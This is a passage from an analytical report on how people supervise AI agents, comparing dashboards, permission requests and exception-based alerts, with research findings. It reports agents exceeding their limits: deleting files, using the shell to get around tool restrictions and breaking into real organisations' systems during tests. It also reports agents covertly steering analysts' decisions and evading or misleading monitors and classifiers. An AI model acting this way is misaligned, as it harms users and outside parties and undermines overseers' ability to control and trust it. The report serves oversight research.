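The trial did not require participants to review code, so it cannot show whether they recognised bad work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined that question more directly in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI's standard display, which shows the plan, every action and the reasons for it, along with summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Most participants found this record wordy or repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. They also missed errors. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices. In six of the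 ticket attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, and none of them reached the right answer.

The failed pizza order shows how a detailed record can mislead. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent logged three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket in the browser held only two items.

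For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand and linked them to marked-up screenshots. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a citation summary explained the answer in prose, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct. They identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary and 65% with the specification.

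The specification also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for the other two. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread a web page, and a flowchart of the plan won't show the mistake.

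The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new participants. They judged eight finished runs, four in the standard display and four in a new one that linked a specification to the full record. Half of the runs had wrong answers. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

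That small gain came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display, not from catching more errors. The averages and percentages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old one. All these estimates are rough. The confidence interval for the time saved in catching errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

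Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that green ticks may be part of the cause. The new display showed a tick beside every requirement listed as met in the agent's record, even when the record was wrong. An operator's dashboard that takes its statuses from the agent's reports has the same weakness.

### Why awareness may not bring control

These results support the main objection to keeping every run in view, that people who see more do not necessarily judge or intervene better. Long and colleagues suggest that people need different information to notice a problem than to fix it. A blinking card is enough to show that an agent has stalled, but a developer has to understand the code to decide whether a busy agent has chosen a sensible approach.

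A dashboard might even erode that understanding by removing bookkeeping that apparently helped people build it. Two participants said that each switch between sessions usually made them reconstruct what the agent was doing, which fixed it in their memory. They did this less with ParallelPilot. Another described "giving up my internal representation", and a fourth noticed that they tended to keep moving forward, asking fewer follow-up questions and inspecting less.

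Obvious signs of trouble do not always help. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

The objection has limits, since sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in control, and both ratings rose slightly. An operator also benefits from noticing a stalled agent after two minutes instead of 40, even if she handles it no better than before.

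Supporters of the view can reply that a summary is meant to direct attention, and that the operator should judge the work from the evidence behind it. That evidence must be very easy to reach, or people will read only the summary. Long and colleagues draw this lesson from their own trial and recommend a one-click route back to the session, with a saved history to help the developer recall where the work stood. They would also vary the level of detail with the task, because a change to a database's structure needs closer review than a corrected typo.

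The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues partly tested this reply, with discouraging results. Their new display linked each requirement to the relevant text, screenshots and original websites, but participants did not catch more errors. One reason may be that the links followed the agent's reasoning. A participant in the second study complained that an agent's citations force the reader to follow the agent's path. A participant in the third study could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent's search had been complete, since there are no screenshots of pages the agent never opened.

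Links are probably more useful when they lead to something other than the agent's account, such as the basket itself for the pizza order, or the cloud service's job page and the results of a test that a person had approved for the invented run. Project Progress Desk partly does this by checking files, but Ye and colleagues have not yet tested whether its users catch more false claims.

A better view will therefore probably help most with problems that are easy to understand once someone sees them. The expiring link is one example, because the operator only needs to see the time on the clock to know what to do. If the retrained model had learned from damaged sales records, the same dashboard could still show a completed job and a green card, and she would have to examine the model's recommendations to discover the problem.

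### Runs of several hours

None of these experiments involved people supervising agents for an afternoon. In the ParallelPilot trial, participants sat in front of three screens for 20 minutes at a time with little else to do. Long and colleagues point out that such short blocks may understate how hard it is to recover context and overstate how well developers remember each session. If so, good records could help more in long runs than the trial suggests. But operators cannot watch a screen for five hours as attentively as for 20 minutes, and they have other work.

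The second and third studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are closer to what an operator does when returning to a finished run. But the researchers had still told participants to look for errors. Several participants said that in everyday life they would want a quicker check, particularly when little was at stake.

Experience from longer use is mixed. Ye and colleagues find their overview helpful after nights and days away. Long and colleagues cite a six-week deployment of three research agents in which users could not manage the volume of information, so the developers sorted the agents' records into categories.

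During a run of several hours, the benefit of a dashboard also depends on when somebody looks at it. Even with a complete and accurate dashboard, the operator in the invented run would have learned about the link 20 minutes after it expired, because she first checked at 17:30.

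## The case for asking permission before risky actions

An approval request holds back a risky action even when nobody is looking at the dashboard. Suppose that at 14:05 in the invented run, the cloud storage was full and the agent decided to delete old sales records to make room. With only a dashboard, the operator would have learned of the deletion at 17:30, when she first checked. If deletions had required her permission, she would have found the agent's request at 17:30, with the records still intact.

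The case is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied public reports of agents that destroyed, altered or leaked files. Among reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, and another 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair. Even a quick warning after the event would not have saved the permanently lost files.

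Asking permission also lets an agent check what the operator meant, which only the operator knows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that a user had asked to "clean up old branches". It prepared to delete branches from the shared copy of the project, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. An automatic check can correctly flag such a deletion as dangerous and still be wrong about whether the user wanted it, which the user can quickly confirm or deny.

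An approval request also leaves a log entry. If the deleted sales records turn out to be needed, the organisation can check what the agent proposed, who allowed it and when. Without a log, it may have only the agent's account of why it thought the deletion was acceptable.

### From proposed action to answer

Every tool call passes through the scaffold, which can hold one back while a person decides. The process has four steps:

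1. The scaffold classifies the proposed action. It may allow file reads automatically, refuse some actions outright and send the rest to a person. It can base the decision on the tool, the file's location, the text of a command or the verdict of another AI model.
2. If the action needs permission, the run pauses before the action takes effect.
3. The operator sees a request, which usually shows the command and sometimes an explanation.
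4. The operator allows the action, changes it or refuses it. After a refusal, the scaffold normally reports the decision to the agent, which can look for another approach or stop.

Several large platforms use versions of this design. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or return the proposed action so that a person can change its details. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, lets developers choose which tool calls need review, and the reviewer can approve, edit or reject each call.

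If the scaffold misclassifies a dangerous action as safe, the agent doesn't pause and nobody receives a request. Zhong and colleagues found that many coding agents sort shell commands by matching the text against patterns. A rule that stops the delete command `rm` does not stop a short Python program that deletes the same file. In 77 of their 290 reports, an agent could use the shell to get around a restriction on its other tools, and in 52 a filter classified a command by its wording rather than its effect.

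### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone cannot show this.

If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a careful operator who reads them all and refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a careless one who refuses 30 at random and stops, on average, about one harmful action. If most requests concern routine commands, as Anthropic thinks likely, a good reviewer should approve nearly all of them.

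Users refuse more often when an agent asks about something larger. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they are willing to disagree. But this rate is not directly comparable to the rate for smaller requests, because a plan contains many choices and a user may reject it just to change one of them.

The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Some of these users may have weighed the risk sensibly, but the pause for approval no longer protects them from the commands they have exempted.

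To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to give them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command they were asked to approve. Testers were less likely to refuse after many earlier requests, a pattern that also appears in research on alarms. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that judges proposed actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Both the testers and the classifier allowed another 110.

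This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, although developers probably don't protect their own work at the same 13.6% rate. The testers had no files to lose. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have assumed that a study would not show them anything harmful. Anthropic ran the comparison while preparing to make the classifier the default in its product, so it had an interest in the result. But the gap is so wide that operators should not assume people will read a request carefully just because it contains an alarming command.

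Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier made the decisions. These figures rely on a model's grading of harm, and because users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

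### Requests in reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of problems with 13 coding agents and similar tools, made public by users and security researchers between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub issue pages. The set consists of 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

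User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to decide. Six reports had both problems.

In one example, OpenAI's Codex made an uninformative permission request after a user asked it to replace a word in a file. The request showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, changed the word and then searched for the result. One of the possible answers allowed Codex to run the editing command from then on without asking. The edit was harmless, but the user would have had to work that out from the code.

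A request to run a short command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file may contain any instructions. An attacker can plant code in a software package that the agent installs. The operator then approves an ordinary build command without knowing that it will also read her private access key. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to also design requests that wear reviewers down or present them with harmless-looking summaries.

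These counts do not show how often permission requests fail. An operator who refuses a dangerous command has no damage to report, so successful refusals are largely missing from the collection. Other causes also appear in the reports more often than user review does. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218, with many reports counted under more than one cause.

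Critics can argue from the 80 cases of automatic approval that a safeguard people switch off is a poor one. Defenders can answer that the harm in those cases shows what happens when agents don't ask for permission. Both points are fair, but the second is less reassuring if users switched the requests off because there were too many. Zhong and colleagues believe this was often the reason, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

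### Whether a human answer is an independent check

An operator may read a request closely and still give the answer the agent has led her towards. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this kind of influence in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial for Anthropic. They recruited 50 professional analysts trained in causal inference, the statistics of whether one thing causes another. Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme, then recommended whether to expand or discontinue it.

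The analysis required four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme |
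| How to weight farms | Count each farm equally | Weight farms by production |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option. The agent could not falsify data, and if the data clearly contradicted its position, it had to change that position. The researchers flipped another coin for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know any of this.

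The analysts agreed with the coin 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had decided independently. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

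The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points) that was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can therefore influence a final decision through choices that nobody thought to submit for approval.

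The trial has several limits. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the agent had explicit orders to argue for one side and that the analysts were new to farming. The trial used a single task with artificial data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started. However, an agent given no instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so ordinary agents also have preferences that could sway an analyst.

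Both options were reasonable, so none of the analysts made an error by agreeing. But the trial shows that a person's agreement adds little independent support when they would probably have agreed with the opposite proposal too. It cannot show how well people stop dangerous actions, because someone who defers on how to weight farms may still refuse to wipe a database.

This also weakens the argument about records. A log can prove that an operator clicked "allow", but not that she reached the decision herself, and her explanation might leave out the agent's part in it. Organisations that treat her approval as a second opinion may be counting the agent's opinion twice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that developers have left users with the duty to check agents but few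 of the means to do it.

### Fewer and clearer requests

People who favor asking permission can accept most of this evidence and still argue that the problem is how agents ask today, rather than asking itself. They would change how often an agent asks, what each request shows and which decisions need permission.

Microsoft argued in a US government consultation on agent security that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. In their own responses, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking for approval of every action.

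Anthropic's auto mode is one attempt to reduce the number of permission requests. It allows file reads and edits inside the project without further checks and sends riskier actions to a classifier. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Asking the user would have been most useful in these cases. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

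Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A human operator normally sees those explanations, but a permission request could give her similar protection by showing the action and its effects first, and the agent's reasons only if she asks for them.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes effects easier to see. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer, where the agent can inspect and undo them. The user's real files stay unchanged until the user reviews a list of what the agent added, changed or deleted. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user when a program tries to open a sensitive file. In the planted-code example, the user would see a question about reading a private key, which is much easier to answer than one about a build command.

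The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in a temporary layer where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed the user less. YoloFS can therefore reduce the number of questions operators face, but a person still has to spot the harmful changes that the agent misses. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display of finished work did not help people catch more errors, so this final review needs its own test.

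YoloFS also protects only files. It cannot undo an email or payment that an agent has sent, so those actions still need permission beforehand or some other way to reverse them.

An agent can also ask for approval of its whole plan, which can replace dozens of decisions with one. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent describes what it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before any work begins. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgment at this level, which is consistent with their high rate of rejecting plans.

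But operators approve a plan before most of the facts are known. The operator in the invented run could have approved "download the supplier's product list" without learning that the link would expire two hours after the file was ready. She also could not have approved deleting old records in advance, because nobody knew that the storage was full. Plan approval therefore works best with a rule that the agent must ask again before doing anything destructive that the plan did not mention.

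An agent's preferences can also shape a result most through its plans. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. Turner recommends standing instructions that make an agent point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These remedies would make the operator's answer more independent, but they take the operator's time, so they suit a few important decisions rather than every command.

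### When nobody answers

Requesting permission makes an action wait, but does not guarantee that anybody will respond. Suppose the agent in the invented run had needed permission to submit the training job at 14:06, because renting a cloud machine costs money. The operator did not look until 17:30. If the job had then waited as long in the queue as before, the model would have been ready at 00:39 instead of 21:15, a delay of three hours and 24 minutes for a request she could answer in seconds.

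Many short delays add up in the same way. An agent that asks ten questions during a run and waits 12 minutes for each answer sits idle for two hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away under the product's original settings, which required approval for every file change and shell command. An operator overseeing several agents may be answering one while the others wait.

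Designers must decide what happens if no one answers a request for permission. A run that waits indefinitely avoids the risky action but may stand idle all night. If the software treats silence as permission, the agent will eventually take the action without anyone's approval. Treating silence as refusal lets the agent try something else, although its second choice may be worse or may need permission too. Claude Code's auto mode turns to a person after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a screen where it can ask, it ends the run instead.

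Waiting is not always safe either. While a run is paused, a rented machine may keep accruing charges, a login may expire, or a half-finished change may leave a website broken. An agent can limit the damage by continuing with work that does not depend on the answer and by asking predictable questions before the operator leaves. In the invented run, the operator could have approved the cost of the cloud machine when she assigned the task, and the agent would have needed to interrupt her only about the deletion.

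## The case for calling a person only when needed

Most of what an agent does doesn't need to be watched or approved. In the invented run, an operator who had already agreed to the cost needed only one message, between 15:10 and 17:10, telling her that nobody had fetched the product list. Exception-based supervision is meant to send that message and very few others.

Supporters of calling a person only when needed argue that operators have little attention to spare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, coding agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, a researcher who watched every agent would have about three to follow all day and no time for research. Reviewing every command also becomes the bottleneck once sessions last hours or multiply, as Vorwerck (2026) describes in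 *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's public API (the interface developers use to build on its models) are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An operator can let the rest go ahead and correct mistakes later, provided she finds them. Even then, if she has to discard a model trained on damaged records, she loses the five hours spent on it.

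People also answer somewhat more carefully when they have had fewer requests. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even early on, though, they approved about five dangerous commands in six, so to be effective a call has to look different from routine requests as well as be rare.

### The dark cockpit

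Airbus applies the same idea to the overhead panel, where pilots manage the aircraft's systems. Airbus' *A330neo cockpit* (2021) explains that lights on this panel show only where somebody needs to act, and that if all are out, the aircraft is ready to fly. This is called the dark cockpit principle. Airbus (2017) defines a button's unlit position as the normal one in its training slides. A light can mark a fault, a system that has activated or a switch the crew has set temporarily.

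When something fails, the cockpit lights show the crew where to look. A Boeing 737 pilot interviewed by the online magazine Planet Lean gives the example of a failed fuel pump. The Master Caution light comes on directly in front of the pilot, and a panel to its right shows the word "fuel". The pilot looks up at the fuel section of the overhead panel and finds the "low pressure" light. The crew can then work out whether the pump has broken or the tank is empty. An alert about an agent could similarly name the run, the part with the problem and the time left to act.

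But only part of the cockpit goes dark. The flight display still shows where the aircraft is heading and how much energy it has, and two trained pilots sit in front of it. An operator who has gone to a meeting has nothing comparable. Airbus's engineers also knew which systems could fail and gave each one a light, whereas an agent may open a browser session that isn't connected to any panel. It is therefore unclear whether an unlit panel can safely mean "normal" for an agent.

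### Paging in software operations

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, similarly avoid requiring anyone to watch a screen for problems, according to Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*. Instead, software sends an engineer an urgent call, known as a page, usually to a phone. A problem deserves a page only if it is urgent, the engineer can do something about it, and it affects users now or soon will. If the engineer would respond in the same mechanical way every time, software should handle the problem.

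Google also puts more effort into detecting symptoms than causes. A slow website is a symptom, which might result from an overloaded processor or a damaged cable. A rule that detects slowness covers both causes, along with others nobody has thought of.

Exception rules can catch some problems the operator did not foresee, which partly answers the objection that they cannot. An operator who has never thought about expiring links can still ask to be called if any file the run needs has not arrived 90 minutes after the agent requested it. In the invented run, that rule would have triggered a call at 15:40, leaving an hour and a half to save the product list.

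Calling a person only when needed depends on staff and procedures that most operators of agents lack. A Google team of 10 to 12 engineers typically has one or two people whose main job is monitoring. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. Some teams also have a second engineer to take calls that the first one misses, a backup that a developer running agents alone doesn't have. Google has found that an incident takes six hours on average, including repairs and a written analysis, so it allows no more than two per 12-hour shift.

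### Three ways to decide when to call

A fixed rule compares a measurement, such as money spent, time without progress or the number of failed attempts, with a limit. People can predict and test what it will do, which is why Google keeps its paging rules simple and avoids systems meant to learn their own thresholds. But a rule that calls a person after 40 minutes without output cannot distinguish a slow job from a crashed one. A simple rule also cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular branch deleted.

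An automatic monitor, often a second AI model, can take more of the context into account. It approves routine actions and blocks or escalates the rest. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has one called Auto-review. The main agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it requests an action outside those limits, a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether to allow it (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

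Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Agent acted | 10,000 |
| Action stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Action went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved it | 713 |
| Reviewer refused it | 7 |
| Agent found a safer way after a refusal | 4 |
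| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests, which would have taken six hours at 30 seconds each. Answering only the remaining three would take 15 minutes, even at five minutes each.

The snapshot cannot show how many calls the reviewer should have made. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far pursuing its task, for example by deleting something irreversibly, so about one in ten went through without a call. It refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from instructions an attacker had planted in material the agent read. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

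Reducing needless interventions can also mean missing more real problems. Anthropic's auto mode uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions, then a slower check to clear most of the harmless ones. It misses 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Without the slower check, it would miss only 6.6% but would block 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

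At its best, a monitor stops the agent when it reaches a decision only a person can make. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

However, Auto mode and Auto-review both look for harmful actions, and neither checks whether the work is progressing. The invented agent did nothing dangerous when it left the product list unfetched, so neither monitor would have called the operator. She would also need a progress monitor, such as the one in ParallelPilot that looks for errors and long inactivity.

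The agent can also decide for itself to stop and ask. Nobody has to specify the condition in advance, and the agent may have learned something during the work that no outside rule covers. For example, it might find two versions of the sales data and ask which one the shop uses. This works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

The most detailed figures on how people and agents share these decisions come from Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and from its public API, where it could examine only individual actions. Privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so Claude classified it.

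Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that beginners approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

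That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed the setting because they disliked it. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Finally, users can redirect the agent when it requests approval, but without those requests they have to interrupt it to make the same correction. A higher rate of interruptions therefore need not mean that people are watching more closely.

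On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns to find the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
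| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

The agent mostly stopped to ask about choices and gaps it had identified. The two most common reasons people interrupted it, which make up almost half the total, were problems it had not raised. Its questions therefore supplement human attention but don't replace it. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

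Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. This trend supports exception-based supervision, although three interventions per session is still a lot for an operator who wants to step away.

On the API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. This may be because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, or because complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

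The study provides less evidence about long runs because the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to sit through. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Later figures suggest that people have continued to loosen control. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. On 14 August the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, so the current share of unattended sessions partly reflects that setting. *AI Agent Autonomy*, published by jellyfishresearch, uses more recent data from a software vendor. It reports that the longest 0.1% of agent runs last over an hour and that supervision is low in more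 than 80% of long turns. The vendor's sample differs from Anthropic's, so the figures don't form a single trend.

### Agents that are always on

Companies now sell agents designed to work without an operator present. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) explains that such an agent sleeps most of the time. When an event wakes it, it does some work, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. The guide lists five components: an inbox for events, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

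Every source sends its events to the inbox, which is a stored list. If each source called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing pieces of work, and a crash could lose an event. With this design, the operator in the invented run would have had to step in less. A timer could have woken the agent at 15:10 to collect the product list, and the cloud service's completion notice could have woken it at 21:15 to test the model.

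Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) describes a consumer version, a personal agent that runs on the company's servers while the user's laptop is closed. It could sort through school emails so that a parent doesn't miss a deadline. Users of Google's Tasks in Gemini can set times or conditions that start a task. The launch listing, Product Hunt's *Gemini Spark*, says the agent is designed to check with the user before major actions. One commenter there asked how the team tunes when the agent interrupts the user, which is the hard part of the approach.

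### Reviewing only finished work

Some teams go further and have people look only at the result. According to Anthropic, an Adobe team's agents build and check product pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers receive finished pull requests (code changes submitted for review before they are added to the shared code). The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning.

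Calling a person only when needed suits work that has no effect until somebody accepts it. A bad pull request does no harm while it waits for review, but a review can't undo an email or payment that has already been sent. The operator also discovers an early mistake only after the agent has built hours of work on it. The final review then has to catch every mistake, and participants in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

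An automatic reviewer can check work before a person does. OpenAI runs one on every pull request and chose to let it miss slightly more errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. The human reviewer has less to read but still cannot assume that an unflagged change is correct.

### Long tasks that still need help

OpenAI's data suggest that people often can't hand over a long task and walk away. The company used an AI classifier to examine the work its researchers gave to coding agents from January to July 2026. It reports that more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human working time involved at least one intervention, and it concludes that agents still need significant human steering as tasks become more complex.

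How much this counts against exception-based supervision depends on who started the intervention. The approach worked as intended if the agent asked a question and the researcher answered, but if the researcher noticed by chance that the agent was going wrong, the figure supports keeping runs in view. OpenAI's total does not separate these cases. It also covers only successes, so readers cannot tell from it how many of those tasks would have failed without help.

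The figure shows that even a capable agent will often need a person on a task of this size. An operator with six such tasks should expect to step in on three or more of them, perhaps several times.

### Mistakes that the agent does not recognise

An agent that has misread a file and shows no doubt about it has no reason to ask for help. A fixed rule may not flag the error either, because the agent keeps working, spends a normal amount and produces output of the right kind.

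Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had instructions to attack a simulated target, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and had identified all three by the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything.

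The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic adds a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It took place in January and was discovered in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns. These tests ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products, so the delays may not be typical, but the transcripts had been available all along.

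Supporters of exception-based supervision can reply that the agent that made the mistake need not be the one to call a person. Anthropic believes monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. When it later tested its monitors on the three main incidents, it found that the auto mode classifier would have blocked two. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it tested them, and the next failure may look different.

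Another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed one of the incidents because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A second model therefore adds little protection if it relies on the first one's account. It needs independent evidence, such as a network log of connections to outside addresses. In the invented run, a monitor could check the project folder for the product list instead of relying on the agent's last message.

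### Whether a rarely called operator is ready

A well-timed call helps only if the person called can handle the problem. Google's *Being On-Call* warns of "operational underload", in which engineers who seldom handle incidents become overconfident or underconfident and discover gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. Google therefore sizes its teams so that everyone is on call at least once or twice a quarter, and runs practice exercises. The warning is based on professional experience, not a controlled study, but some ParallelPilot participants reported a similar loss of understanding within 20 minutes.

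The operator of an agent may have even less context than Google's engineers, who know the services they answer for. She may be hearing about a file, a subagent or a supplier's website for the first time. If the call about the product list came at 17:00, she would have ten minutes to remember why the run needed it.

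## How much monitoring one person can do

Each of the three views relies on a different human ability. An operator who watches every run must stay alert for rare problems for hours. An operator who grants permissions must answer requests about as fast as the agents make them, or runs will queue up waiting for her. An operator who expects to be called only when something is wrong can ignore most of the work, but when called, she must quickly understand an unfamiliar problem and still know how to fix it.

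Researchers have measured some of these abilities with radar displays, flight simulators and robots. Most of their experiments lasted between a few minutes and two hours, and the machines were much simpler than an AI agent.

### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He built a clock test that imitated a radar display and published his experiments in 1948. People watched a plain dial for two hours while its hand moved one step a second. About 12 times each half hour, the hand moved two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key.

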